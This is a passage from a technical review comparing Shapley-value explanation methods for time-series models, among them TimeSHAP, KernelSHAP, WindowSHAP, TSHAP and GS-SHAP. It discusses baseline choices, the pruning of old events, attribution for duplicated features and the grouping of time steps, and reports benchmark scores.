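| Artificial signals | 0.87 / −0.18 | −0.30 / 0.55 | −0.27 / 0.55 | −0.23 / 0.49 |
| Artificial signals with fixed features | 0.92 / 0.22 | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.15 / 0.39 |
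| Single heartbeats | 0.83 / 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.48 |
| Heart recordings with age and sex | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.61 |
| Engine sensor | 0.86 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.39 | −0.02 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.41 |
| Chip-factory sensor | 0.54 / −0.08 | 0.04 / −0.02 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.09 / 0.15 |

On the first set of artificial signals, GRAIL is far ahead of the other methods with realistic replacements and far behind them with splicing. Menadjiev and colleagues use "teaching-to-the-test" for the advantage a method gets when the test fills gaps the same way it does, and GRAIL has this advantage in their own results with realistic replacements. On each of the four real datasets, at least one competitor scored higher than GRAIL under splicing, so their table does not support their claim that GRAIL still wins on real data under the rule that favors the other methods.

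The choice of generator also affects the balance. On artificial signals, replacing GRAIL's standard generator with a neural network lowered its score for realistic replacements from 0.66 to 0.61 and raised its score for splicing from −0.09 to 0.34. A check also showed that the standard generator did not correctly reproduce how much real signals vary, so its replacements are plausible but don't faithfully sample what could have occurred.

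These results give no reason to prefer TimeSHAP to KernelSHAP when both can perturb the whole signal. KernelSHAP scored higher on five of the six datasets under each rule, often by a small margin. The experiment compares ways of removing parts of a complete signal. It does not test the original criticism about recurrent networks, because all the models were InceptionTime classifiers, which are convolutional networks with no hidden state to reset or freeze.

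### Old events and duplicated information

Sahatova and colleagues say TimeSHAP's pruning assumes that only recent events are relevant. That is slightly unfair, because the algorithm checks the old events' combined attribution before merging them. But how much it can prune varies between applications.

TimeSHAP's pruning would probably achieve little on Zhao and colleagues' LSTMs, which relied almost evenly on all 24 steps of their window. In the fraud data, the pruning tolerance of 0.025 was about 4% of the average amount that TimeSHAP divided among the events. If 24 steps had equal influence, each would account for slightly more than 4%, so TimeSHAP could not discard even the oldest one.

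This comparison is rough. Zhao and colleagues' profiles average the absolute values of the attributions, whereas pruning depends on the net effect, which can be smaller. A day of weather readings also differs from a bank account with hundreds of routine logins, where most old events are probably irrelevant.

The baseline can also change which time steps appear influential. The LSTM that forecast an exchange rate seemed to rely more on recent inputs: the average position of its influential inputs was 14.3. When Zhao and colleagues replaced absent values with predictions from the remaining inputs, that average moved back three steps, to about the middle of the window. For the other two LSTMs, the same change moved it by one step or less.

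The best evidence that whole-sequence perturbation can locate old influences comes from two signals that Zhao and colleagues planted in artificial data. With TimeSHAP's cells as players, the estimated midpoints were within a step of the true ones, as they were with their own method. An explanation limited to the final step would have missed both signals. Because the correct answer was known in advance, this is a stronger test than the agreement of fraud analysts or a high deletion score.

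Perturbing the whole sequence does not determine how to divide credit between duplicate features. In Zhao and colleagues' test with two noisy copies of one signal, the pair received roughly its full joint value when each feature at each step was a separate player. When each feature's entire history was one player, as in TimeSHAP's feature-wise explanations, the pair received 347% of that value on average, and the result varied greatly between training runs.

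The attributions still added up correctly, because the other features' attributions made up the difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that removing one copy's whole history while keeping the other's creates a very unrealistic input, since the two copies normally agree. Developers should therefore be wary of large feature-wise attributions when several inputs record nearly the same thing, such as a customer's city and the location of their IP address.

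### Grouping events

Treating several events as one player can make an explanation easier to read and reduce the computation it needs. WindowSHAP groups consecutive steps in three ways. The stationary version cuts the sequence into equal segments, the sliding version moves a window along the sequence, and the dynamic version keeps splitting the sequence until it meets a stopping rule.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim's method, TSHAP, also uses a sliding window, but it treats the steps inside the window as one player and all the other steps as a second. It computes the window's attribution with the same formula TimeSHAP uses to test a block of old events, then gives each step the average attribution of the windows that contain it. Each window's Shapley value is exact, but the windows overlap, so the step averages are not guaranteed to add up to the prediction minus the base value.

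On the sine-wave data, TSHAP and sliding WindowSHAP both scored 0.91 for agreement with the correct attributions. Stationary WindowSHAP scored 0.80 and dynamic WindowSHAP scored 0.53. TSHAP took 6 seconds for the whole test set, while the three versions of WindowSHAP took between 9 and 534 seconds.

Results on real data were less clear. Le Nguyen and Ifrim ran a deletion test on five datasets, and TSHAP had the best average score, 0.21, against 0.19 for sliding WindowSHAP. On the wine dataset, TSHAP scored 0.06, lower than random attributions at 0.15. The test replaced the most important steps with zeros, even though Le Nguyen and Ifrim also show that zeros often push classifiers strongly toward one class.

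Fixed windows can also split a meaningful group of events. Sahatova and colleagues work with records of business processes, such as loan applications, and try to keep related activities together. They estimate the probability $T$ of each transition by counting how often one activity follows another. Each transition inside a segment adds a penalty of $-\log T$, and each boundary between segments adds a fixed penalty $\beta$.

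A transition adds nothing to the objective if a boundary falls on it, so the objective is minimized by cutting wherever $-\log T$ exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, every transition with a probability below about 14% is cut. Checking documents after receiving an application is routine, so the two events stay together, while an unusual jump to making an offer starts a new segment. KernelSHAP then switches whole segments on and off, and an LSTM predicts the outcome from each altered sequence. Because the boundaries depend only on the records and not on the LSTM, opposing effects can still cancel within a segment.

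Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, group the variables as well as the time steps. Their method, GS-SHAP, puts variables that depend strongly on one another into the same group, then divides each group's timeline where the distribution of its values changes. Each resulting segment is a player, which might be two moving averages of a share price over the past week.

They compared it with five other explainers on bidirectional LSTMs, which read each window both forwards and backwards. A deletion test measured how much the prediction error rose as they removed the highest-ranked inputs. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

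| Explainer | Phone motion sensors | Electrical load | Heart recordings | Share returns (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.52 | 10.3 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.29 | 14.9 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
| WindowSHAP | 1.91 | 17.3 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
| TSHAP | 3.09 | 24.4 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.45 | 22.2 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
| GS-SHAP | 3.96 | 26.5 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

All the methods and the test replaced absent values with averages, so GS-SHAP's baseline gave it no advantage over the others. When Kim and Park used zeros or noise instead, GS-SHAP's score on the electrical data fell by less than 5%. But they did not test whether it would keep its lead with realistic replacements, which had overturned the ranking in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

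KernelSHAP's low scores may be largely due to sampling error. Each window of electrical data has 672 cells, which GS-SHAP reduces to about 24 players. In Kim and Park's timing tests, KernelSHAP had to estimate all 672 attributions from at most 50 perturbed inputs. If they used a similar number for the deletion test, the comparison mainly shows that it is easier to estimate a few values than hundreds.

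Kim and Park also planted known patterns in artificial data. The cells GS-SHAP highlighted overlapped best with the correct ones, scoring 0.40 on average, compared with 0.32 for SequenceSHAP and about 0.08 for TimeSHAP and KernelSHAP. As they acknowledge, each planted pattern was itself a group of variables over one segment of time, which is the kind of player their method creates.

Tests by other researchers were less favourable. Zhao and colleagues planted two signals centred on steps 9 and 17 of a window. GS-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5, reversing their order, while their own method placed them at 9.4 and 16.4. Menadjiev and colleagues found that GS-SHAP did worse than TimeSHAP on all six of their datasets under splicing, whereas Kim and Park had found that it did better on all four of theirs. Menadjiev and colleagues wrote their own version of GS-SHAP and explained a different type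 of network, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.
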